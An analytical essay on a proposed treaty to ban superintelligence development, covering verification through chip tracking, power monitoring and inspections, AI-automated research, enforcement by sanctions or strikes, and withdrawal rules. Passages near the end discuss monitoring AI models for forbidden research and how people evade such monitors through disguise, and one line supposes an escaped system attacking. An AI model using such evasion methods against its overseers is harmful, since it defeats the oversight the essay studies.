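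Researchers would also have trouble knowing what was forbidden. The agreement does not say how large an improvement has to be to count as "significant" or "dramatic", and a researcher may not know how large an improvement is until the experiment is over. The exemption for applications is just as uncertain. The transformer's inventors were working on machine translation, which looks like a narrow application, but the design turned out to be useful for far more than translation. Safety research can be hard to classify too. Researchers interested in AI safety helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots good enough to sell.

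In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs. They could name the experiments because they had a good idea of what might go wrong. AI researchers often don't know which change to an algorithm will produce a leap in ability, so it is harder to specify which research to forbid.

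The office could answer questions about borderline projects, and frequent rulings would make the rules clearer. But its director could also change the boundaries immediately, for up to 30 days. This might help contain a dangerous discovery, but it could also make scientists' work suddenly illegal. A narrower first version might ban only research on training across separate sites and on evading the limits, which is easier to define and has fewer civilian uses. Algorithms would still improve, so the parties would have to keep lowering the FLOP limits.

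### When AI does the research

Scher and colleagues warned that the limits in the MIRI agreement would not be enough once AI could do much of the work of AI research. A treaty would then also have to control inference, the running of existing models, which would require more intrusive measures. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to make this necessary.

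A year later, AI was doing a large share of the research at one leading company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, said that Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

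Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and used Claude models to rate how much of the work AI had done. Those ratings could easily be wrong, and the tasks that Claude leads may not be the most important ones. But the rise since February is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion that AI's role is growing quickly.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic made METR remove from the published version most of the material METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July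 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. That is possible, but the extrapolation extends a short trend at one company, and METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. The case for changing the treaty holds even if full recursive self-improvement is further away, because existing models can already speed up the research that the MIRI agreement would forbid.

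The research ban applies whether people or machines do the work. A state that signed the agreement and stopped all large training runs would still break the ban if it secretly set thousands of copies of an existing model to work on better algorithms. But the drafters planned to enforce the ban largely by keeping track of human researchers, and a data centre running forbidden research could look much like one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues themselves say it is far easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

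Using existing models to generate training data for new ones could also weaken the FLOP limits. The agreement defines a training run as computation that changes a model's weights, which seems to exclude the computation an older model uses to generate the data. A new model trained within the limit could then learn much of what a far larger model had learned. Inspectors could keep this technique off the approved list, but the list applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP.

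The limit on training would still slow automated research. Automated research, like human research, requires testing ideas, and the value of some improvements appears only in large experiments, which the treaty would forbid. Anthropic's acceleration took place with enormous computing power and no such restriction. But the transformer needed only a small experiment, so a ban on large ones might not stop the next invention of that kind.

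A treaty signed now would therefore need rules for running models as well as training them. Miotti's 2023 draft already forbids possessing or using any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, but few governments would agree to switch off the AI that their citizens and companies use every day. A more acceptable rule might let most existing models run freely and require close supervision of those that are best at AI research. Capability tests like those Scholefield and colleagues propose would work better here than in decisions about training, because the models already exist and testers would be looking for one skill.

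Such a rule would work only for models that their developers still control. If downloadable models stay about three months behind the best closed models on sale, anyone will soon be able to download a model about as good at AI research as today's best closed models. After that, no treaty could recall it, and governments could control its use only through the chips that run it.

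## How compliance would be checked

A state that joined a ban on superintelligence would have to convince the other members that it was obeying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would need to confirm:

- the owner of a declared data centre really did the computing it reported
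- that computing was within the rules
- the same chips did no other large job
- the state has no large hidden group of chips

A party that wanted to cheat would choose the claim that was easiest to fake, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check. For example, inspectors could monitor every declared chip perfectly and still miss a training run on undeclared chips in a hidden building.

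Most plans for verification track chips, because AI models can't be trained or run without them. Chips are also expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. Tracking software would be much harder, since anyone can copy a model's weights or training code, and no inspector could prove that every copy was gone. Tracking chips works best for large training runs. Research may need only a handful of chips, so inspectors would have to check it in other ways.

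### Finding the chips that already exist

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 20.2 million AI chips have been produced. Investigators can trace 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but roughly a million, or 5% of the total.

Some of the missing chips are probably in China, where Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. A million H100s working together could match the largest training runs of 2026 in under two weeks. A count that misses a million chips therefore can't rule out a secret project, so inspectors would also have to look for the buildings that house the chips.

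Under the MIRI agreement, each government would do most of the searching for AI chips on its own territory. It would order owners to report every cluster of more than 16 H100s and compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. It would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, buy chips from owners who preferred to sell, and run sting operations against smugglers. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records and visit suspicious sites.

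Sales records are better evidence when the seller is outside the country under suspicion. American officials can get NVIDIA's records of its sales to China, but they would depend on a Chinese company's records for chips made by Huawei.

A data centre with 10,000 or more H100s is hard to miss because it covers a lot of ground, gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect and needs its own electrical equipment. Finding one does not always require secret intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists, a private research group, produced *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, for example.

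Scher and colleagues would check the biggest clusters first, because these hold most of the chips and could be used to break the agreement soonest. The table uses their assumption that a violator could get about 10¹⁵ operations a second from each H100. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, with 700 watts for the H100 itself and about the same again for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

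| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban | Deadline to register | Best checks for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, visits |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, visits |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, visits |
| 100 | 140 kW | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, visits, whistleblowers |
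| 16 | 22 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |

This two-year timetable, from an appendix, conflicts with the agreement's main text, which gives states only 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Two years is more realistic, but a cluster of just under 100 H100s could finish about six forbidden training runs in that time.

### How large a hidden site could be

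The largest AI sites use as much electricity as a city. Hyperion, a site Meta has announced, could eventually draw five gigawatts. A secret site would have to be much smaller, or share a connection with something else that uses a lot of power.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) treats a site as a possible host for hidden chips if its average load is more than five times the chips' load. By that rule, a factory that uses 10 megawatts on average could hide up to 2 megawatts of computing, or about 1,400 H100s. An official who saw only the electricity bill might attribute the increase to a busy year. The same 2 megawatts would be more suspicious at a warehouse with no obvious business.

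Those 1,400 chips would reach the MIRI agreement's limit in about eight days, but they would need more than 20 years to match the largest training runs of 2026. Electricity records therefore protect well against a secret project on the scale of today's leading companies but poorly against a smaller breach. A limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would need other checks as well.

A government could also build its own power supply and hide the chips underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state might be able to hide a working underwater site with 100,000 H100s completely, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would be much more likely to detect the site during construction or maintenance, if someone was already watching the shipyards and cable-laying ships. Underground sites would be easier to build and repair, but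 perhaps easier to find once built. *How to Catch a GPU* also concludes that hiding a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that inspectors could not fully rule one out.

If intelligence agencies found a suspicious building, the MIRI agreement would allow a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search anyone who left. But the agreement's council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused state no right to refuse an inspection, and an AI treaty could copy that rule.

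### Training spread over many small sites

Developers are getting better at training one model in several places at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that this will soon be nearly as efficient as training in one place, and that inspectors will therefore have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

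The study of grid monitoring works out what this would mean in the United States. To finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years on groups of 16 chips, a cheat would need about 130 sites. Roughly 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a group of that size, not counting data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which would already be on the register. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of the 235,000, the chance that they miss all 130 is about

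(1 − f)¹³⁰

This falls to 5% when f is 2.3%, which takes about 5,400 visits. Over two years, that is 2,700 visits a year, and inspectors would have an even chance of finding one of the sites within about five and a half months.

The result is encouraging, but smaller runs would be harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only one or two sites, and random visits would be almost useless.

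Finding the chips would not by itself show a violation, because 16 H100s are legal unless their owner links them to others or uses them for forbidden training. An inspector who found them would still have to learn what they were computing and which other sites they were exchanging data with.

A government could easily make a few thousand visits a year to businesses on its own territory. But the MIRI agreement allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so a rival government would have to rely on the host's inspectors, perhaps sending its own officials along on a random sample of their visits.

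Spreading a secret project across many sites also creates problems for the cheater, because each new site adds people who know about the project, and it still has to obtain chips. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory to work even against a scattered project.

### Counting new chips at the factory

New chips are easier to count than old ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the MIRI agreement, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record everything that leaves.

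The MIRI agreement would have inspectors track the parts from the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging, assembly and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Since every such chip needs its own memory, they could also compare the number of finished chips with the amount of memory delivered. A factory that could not provide this tracking would have to stop making AI chips until it could.

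Once the chips' locations are recorded, inspectors need to confirm that the chips stay there. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples from manufacture until destruction. If 1% of a million chips, or 10,000, had disappeared, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The check would not show where the missing chips had gone.

Counting chips at the factory would need no new technology, except perhaps a hard-to-forge identity mark for each chip. Getting access would be harder, because inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and China has spent years trying to build a supply chain that foreigners can't control. Secret factories are less of a worry, because the most advanced chip factories depend on ASML's machines.

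### Gathering the chips in declared sites

The MIRI agreement would then bring every cluster above the limit into a site that inspectors could monitor, though owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could usually stay where they were, with cameras and seals added. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100s would move them into larger buildings and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

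Each state would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors saw them destroyed, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and repair it elsewhere. Inspectors would need to be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Inspectors in a declared data centre could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and look for rooms missing from the plans. They could then determine the site's computing power with some confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that physical counts could begin at once, but that confirming a chip's location remotely would require better security in the chips.

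The IAEA already does similar work. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI. The comparison works well for counting chips but less well for checking how they are used. A seal can show that nobody has moved a container of uranium, but someone can use a chip in violation of an agreement without moving it.

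### What the chips are doing

Inspectors must then distinguish training new models from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions with existing ones. During training, groups of chips constantly send one another updates to the model's weights, but they exchange much less data when answering questions. Inspectors could use this difference to detect training, or make training impractical by allowing only slow connections between groups of chips.

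The difference between training a model and running it is becoming less useful for checking compliance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so much of the computing goes into running the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that slow connections might barely delay this kind of training.

A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The operator of a data centre would record the code, the data and intermediate versions of each model. Inspectors would choose segments at random, run them again on chips they trusted and see whether the results matched. They would also use power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the declared jobs made up only 80% of that total, the operator would have to explain the rest.

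Baker and colleagues caution that operators might fake records well enough to pass, and that meters are imprecise. If the margin of error were 5%, an operator with 100,000 H100s at a site could hide undeclared work by the equivalent of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days.

Baker and colleagues avoid part of this problem by considering only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 times the MIRI agreement's limit. Their fairly optimistic conclusions therefore apply to a looser ban than the one MIRI proposes.

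Inspectors could see more by attaching network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Copying all the data would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips. Inspectors could also use confidential computing, a feature some chips already have, which can run an agreed program on secret data and sign the result to prove which program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot project with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

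Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 flaws in related technologies made by itself and its competitor AMD. A government that wanted to cheat would have far more money than a student and could open up the chips in its own laboratories.

No single method has to be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that a government inside a treaty wants to keep its cheating secret, so one detection is enough to ruin the plan. Five independent checks that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together catch it 83% of the time. But all five would have to cover the same violation and fail for different reasons. Five checks on declared data centres would not find an undeclared one, and a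 government that had bribed the inspectors might defeat several checks at once.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Devices that monitor what a chip is doing could also be used to steal a company's model, its customers' data or a military plan. Inspections that expose too much can make a treaty unacceptable even to governments that intend to obey it, as Coe and Vaynman found with earlier weapons.

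Harack and colleagues would deal with this by having the rivals build a neutral data centre together, which both would guard and neither could secretly alter. It relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but a different file would give a different string. If the United States wanted to check a job in a Chinese data centre, the process would go like this:

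1. Equipment in the Chinese data centre records commitments to the job's code and data.
2. China later sends the files to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and run American tests on them.
4. Only the result, such as a pass or a fail, leaves the building.

The Americans would learn whether a Chinese computing job broke the rules without seeing the model, and the Chinese would not see the American tests, so they could not tailor a model to pass them. Nobody has built a centre that works this way, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest using simple devices made with older manufacturing methods, which both sides could inspect or produce together.

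Monitored equipment might still leak information through radio waves or tiny changes in its power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* analyses such leaks with the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the ratio of signal strength to noise. Shielding and added noise reduce the rate. According to the analysis, the cost of parts would not prevent anyone from limiting leaks to a few kilobits per second.

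If a spy could send out only one kilobit per second, extracting a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than a minute. Limits on the rate of outgoing data could therefore protect a model's weights very well, but not a password or a short description of a new training method.

Military and intelligence data centres are harder to check. The MIRI agreement would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Governments probably wouldn't sign without some exception of this kind, but it would also give them an obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment now, so that inspectors could later visit the chips without seeing the equipment.

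Declaring where data centres are could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other the locations of their nuclear weapons bases.

### Checking limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing the research a treaty forbids. Tracking chips helps only a little, because about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Some ideas also need large experiments, which are easier to detect.

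Inspectors would therefore have to watch people as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could keep track of where most of these people worked. If several well-known experts left their jobs and stopped publishing, for example, intelligence agencies would have reason to investigate.

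Inspectors would interview researchers about their work since the ban began and check colleagues' accounts for contradictions. An official from the researcher's own country would attend each interview to prevent mistreatment. Lie detectors would add little, because their reliability for screening is unproven.

Auditors could work full-time at companies that still had the skills to do forbidden research. The United States has stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. AI tools could search the companies' code for new training methods and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher also wants inspectors to review the code of permitted training runs. A secret laboratory might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use it in a large declared data centre.

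Whistleblowers would probably be the best source of information about undeclared projects. The MIRI agreement would let them report anonymously, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher suggests paying them as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

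The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of doing so, independently of the others. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A secret project known to that many people would have a 94% chance of exposure within a year, compared with about 10% for a project known to ten. The chance per person could be much lower than 1% in a state that chose loyal staff and threatened their relatives.

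The small number of experts gives inspectors a short list of people to watch, but it also means that a secret project may not need many people. The ban itself would discourage others from joining such a project. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

### How automated research weakens the checks

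All these methods become less effective as AI takes over research, which is already happening at Anthropic. Ten trusted people with thousands of copies of a capable model might do work that once took hundreds of people. A state would still need some staff to give orders and maintain the equipment, but there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might talk, change jobs or seek asylum.

Inspectors could instead monitor the AI models, by requiring declared data centres to scan the instructions models receive and the answers they give for signs of forbidden research. They could also require chips to run only approved models. Baker and colleagues mention that models could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Constantly monitoring a model raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist, so these checks could be stricter than any that people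 would accept for themselves.

People can evade monitoring by disguising forbidden research as something else, just as they trick today's models into giving forbidden answers. Monitoring also works only on chips that inspectors know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that it will get worse if AI can do research alone, because a cheater will then need chips but not experts. Inspectors would have to rely on finding small hidden clusters, which they are worst at finding.

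### What is ready now

| Method | State of the technology in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity data | Ready for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Sales records and factory counts | Ready, given access | Smuggled chips, unreliable records |
| Seals, cameras and resident inspectors | Ready | Secret military sites |
| Power meters and repeated work | Needs development | Margins of error, faked records |
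| Network taps | Needs development | New hardware for full coverage |
| Security features in chips | Exist, but probably insecure | Years to replace the chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready | Small, loyal or automated teams |
| AI review of code and of other AI's work | Similar tools in commercial use | Proof that the operator hid nothing |

Existing methods can show where most chips are, but most methods for showing what the chips are doing still need work. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and install separate monitoring devices, whereas new security features in the chips would take several years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years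 to develop good versions of those features. Installing them would take longer, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion at 2023 prices.

Baker and colleagues also believe that states could eventually verify such rules, but the two groups are not fully independent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, contributed to both studies, and Scher contributed to the Oxford one. Neither group has tested a complete system against a government determined to cheat. In June 2026, Scher still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that needed substantial research.

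If the MIRI agreement took effect before the verification devices were ready, it would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. This is a reliable check because a chip without power can't train anything, but it could shut down AI services that people use every day. Governments could make that less likely by paying for the devices and testing them in their own data centres now, without waiting for a treaty.

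## How the treaty would be enforced

Once inspectors find a violation, only governments can punish it or stop it by force. The MIRI agreement lets its members escalate from a written question to military strikes. Supporters of a ban have discussed strikes for years. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Time* that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

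### From suspicion to force

Suppose American satellites spot an unregistered warehouse that draws 14 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, in a member state other than China. The United States has no duty to look for such sites, because Scher and colleagues expect governments to spy for their own safety. If it shares the images, they go to the agreement's technical body, which must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China.

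Any member can raise a formal concern. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A member that already has credible evidence can skip this exchange and request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must approve the request unanimously. The host state then has 24 hours to admit inspectors whom both it and the accusing state have accepted.

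These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they would give the warehouse time to finish four forbidden training runs, at 28 hours each, before its government had to explain itself. A run as large as the biggest of 2026 would take the same chips about three years, which leaves ample time to stop it. Finished models are harder to contain. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights fits on a one-terabyte drive that someone could carry out of the site. Searching everyone who leaves might not be enough, because a one-gigabit internet connection could send the model abroad in a little over two hours.

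If the inspectors confirmed a breach, the council could impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. It would have no police or army, so the members would have to carry out the sanctions and any attack themselves. They could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Researchers who moved to those countries to do forbidden work would risk arrest.

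The agreement allows forcible measures, called Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. Except in an emergency, members must try milder measures first. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow the target state's government.

| Step | Who decides | If the United States or China is accused |
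|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence | Each government | Its rival can still share what it knows |
| Request for an explanation | Any member | It must answer within five days |
| Challenge inspection | Council, unanimously | It can block the inspection |
| Finding of a violation | Council, unanimously | It can block the finding |
| Sanctions | Each government | Other states can impose their own |
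| Cyberattack, seizure or strike | Any member with "credible evidence" | Its rival can act alone |
| Review of the attack | Council, unanimously | Either power can block a ruling |

### When the accused sits on the council

The agreement requires unanimity for all "proactive" council decisions. It does not define the word, but a finding that a member has broken the rules presumably counts. China and the United States could therefore block rulings against themselves as well as inspections.

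Under the treaty, one government could decide alone to bomb a building, but two would have to agree before anyone could inspect it. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to choose between sanctions, withdrawal and an attack, with only its own intelligence to go on. If it attacked, it could then veto a ruling that the attack was unjustified. Smaller members would have even less protection. Norway, for example, could demand an explanation from the United States but could not make the council act if the explanation was false.

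The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections harder to block. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If a council made up only of the United States and China adopted this rule, neither could vote on a request by one to inspect the other, so every such request would be approved automatically. The existing cap of 20 inspections a year in each country would limit harassment. Neither government would like this arrangement, but without it the agreement has no peaceful way to settle the most serious accusation, that one of them is violating it.

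Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own intelligence services, and observe that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its safety requires. A treaty can still make it easier for a state to prove that it is complying.

### Leaving the agreement

The agreement has no end date. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. This wording comes from older treaties and lets each state judge for itself whether that has happened. A departing member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over its registered chip clusters and its chip-making machines, or destroy them under supervision. After it leaves, the other members may still attack it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

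Without a rule on withdrawal, leaving the treaty would be the easiest way to get around its limits. A state could keep 100,000 H100 chips in a declared data centre, obey every limit, leave legally and then match the largest training runs of 2026 in about four months. North Korea took this route with nuclear technology.

International law allows such a clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty is released from its duties unless the treaty provides otherwise. A partial precedent dates from 2009, when the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to take it back if the buyer left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their clause goes further than those they found in earlier treaties.

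Countries with few chips would lose little by promising to give them up. Those that buy chips from abroad might accept a duty to return them as a condition of sale. The United States would find the promise much harder to make, because it would have to agree to give up, under Chinese supervision, the hardware that its hospitals, banks and armed forces were using for permitted AI. China would have to promise to surrender the chip industry it has worked hard to build. Even if both governments agreed in order to bind each other, it is hard to imagine two-thirds of the US Senate voting for the treaty.

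A government that left the treaty in order to race would keep its chips even if the treaty required it to dismantle them. The requirement would mainly warn other states, because a government that gave notice and refused to dismantle anything would reveal its intentions up to a year before it was free to act. A milder rule, letting a departing state keep its chips for as long as inspectors could stay with them, would give much of the same warning.

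Scher and colleagues also mention ways to make withdrawal physically difficult. The United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular licences from several members and stop working when a licence lapsed, or members could put their main data centres in third countries. Any of these would make it harder for a state to race after leaving, but would also let a rival shut down part of that state's economy during an unrelated dispute, for example over Taiwan.

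### The law on using force

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. Otherwise, a state may use force only in self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and conclude that it must. Others believe that states keep an older right to strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that such an act could be justified only by a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". In 2002 the US government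 claimed a broader right to act against threats before they were imminent. A UN panel rejected that claim in 2004 and advised states to take such threats to the Security Council.

Article XII of the MIRI agreement asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. This goes beyond even the broader American claim, which concerned enemies who might attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a state that trains one may not intend any harm. If the system escaped, any attack would come from the system rather than from a state.

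The best legal argument for Article XII is that the last chance to stop a superintelligence might come months before it hurt anyone, whereas Webster's test assumes that the victim can still defend itself at the last moment. Some lawyers already interpret "imminent" to include the final opportunity to prevent an attack. But if courts accepted this for AI, governments could use the same reasoning to justify bombing any foreign laboratory whose research they feared.

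Members could instead consent in advance to the use of force against them. The African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. An assembly of all the members makes that decision, whereas Article XII would let any member act alone. The UN Charter also overrides other treaties, and many lawyers doubt that a state can permanently give up its protection from attack. Members' consent would also provide no legal basis for strikes on countries that had never joined.

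Milder enforcement measures raise fewer legal problems. States can generally refuse to sell chips or grant visas, subject to their trade agreements. A cyberattack that wrecks machinery probably counts as a use of force, but lawyers disagree about whether one that quietly spoils a training run does too.

Governments have reacted very differently to similar attacks. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but few governments protested when Israel destroyed a Syrian one in 2007. In 2025 the United States described its strikes on Iran as collective self-defence, while Russia and China condemned them. A state that bombed a data centre could expect its friends and enemies to disagree about whether Article 51 of the UN Charter permitted the attack as self-defence.

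### What sanctions and strikes did to three nuclear programmes

Scher and colleagues cite the campaigns against Iraq and Iran as precedents for Protective Actions, and North Korea as a state that faced sanctions after leaving a treaty. These cases show that such measures are possible, but the results were mixed.

An Israeli raid in 1981 destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. According to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, the raid also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with much more money and staff. Bombing did not end that programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors found and dismantled the equipment, while sanctions kept Iraq from replacing it and impoverished ordinary Iraqis. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed the inspections. The inspectors had left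 just before the bombing and returned only in late 2002, a few months before the American invasion.

In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspicious sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but then suspended its withdrawal. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. Instead, a deal froze plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty and tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017. UN sanctions eventually banned most of its exports, but by 2025 it was thought to have about 50 warheads.

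Iran has faced every step on the enforcement ladder. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon installed more. Sanctions on oil and banking then helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, which increased the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Trump abandoned the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Three years later Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, not far short of the 90% typically used in weapons.

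Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes set Iran's nuclear program back one to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at only a few months. Iran restricted inspections, and the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and the Gulf states and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. When a ceasefire took effect in April, inspectors still had not accounted for the uranium.

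In all three countries, inspectors and negotiated limits achieved more for their cost than bombs did. Strikes delayed the target's work, but they also gave it a reason to hide that work and expel the inspectors who could have found it. North Korea got its bomb partly because attacking the country was too dangerous.

Bombing might delay an AI project for longer than a nuclear program. Iran could build new centrifuges, but most countries could not replace 10,000 advanced chips if the main producers refused to sell them. However, AI expertise would survive an attack, as nuclear expertise would, and the model's weights might too. An improved algorithm could let the surviving staff resume with fewer chips than they had lost.

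### Deterrence by sabotage

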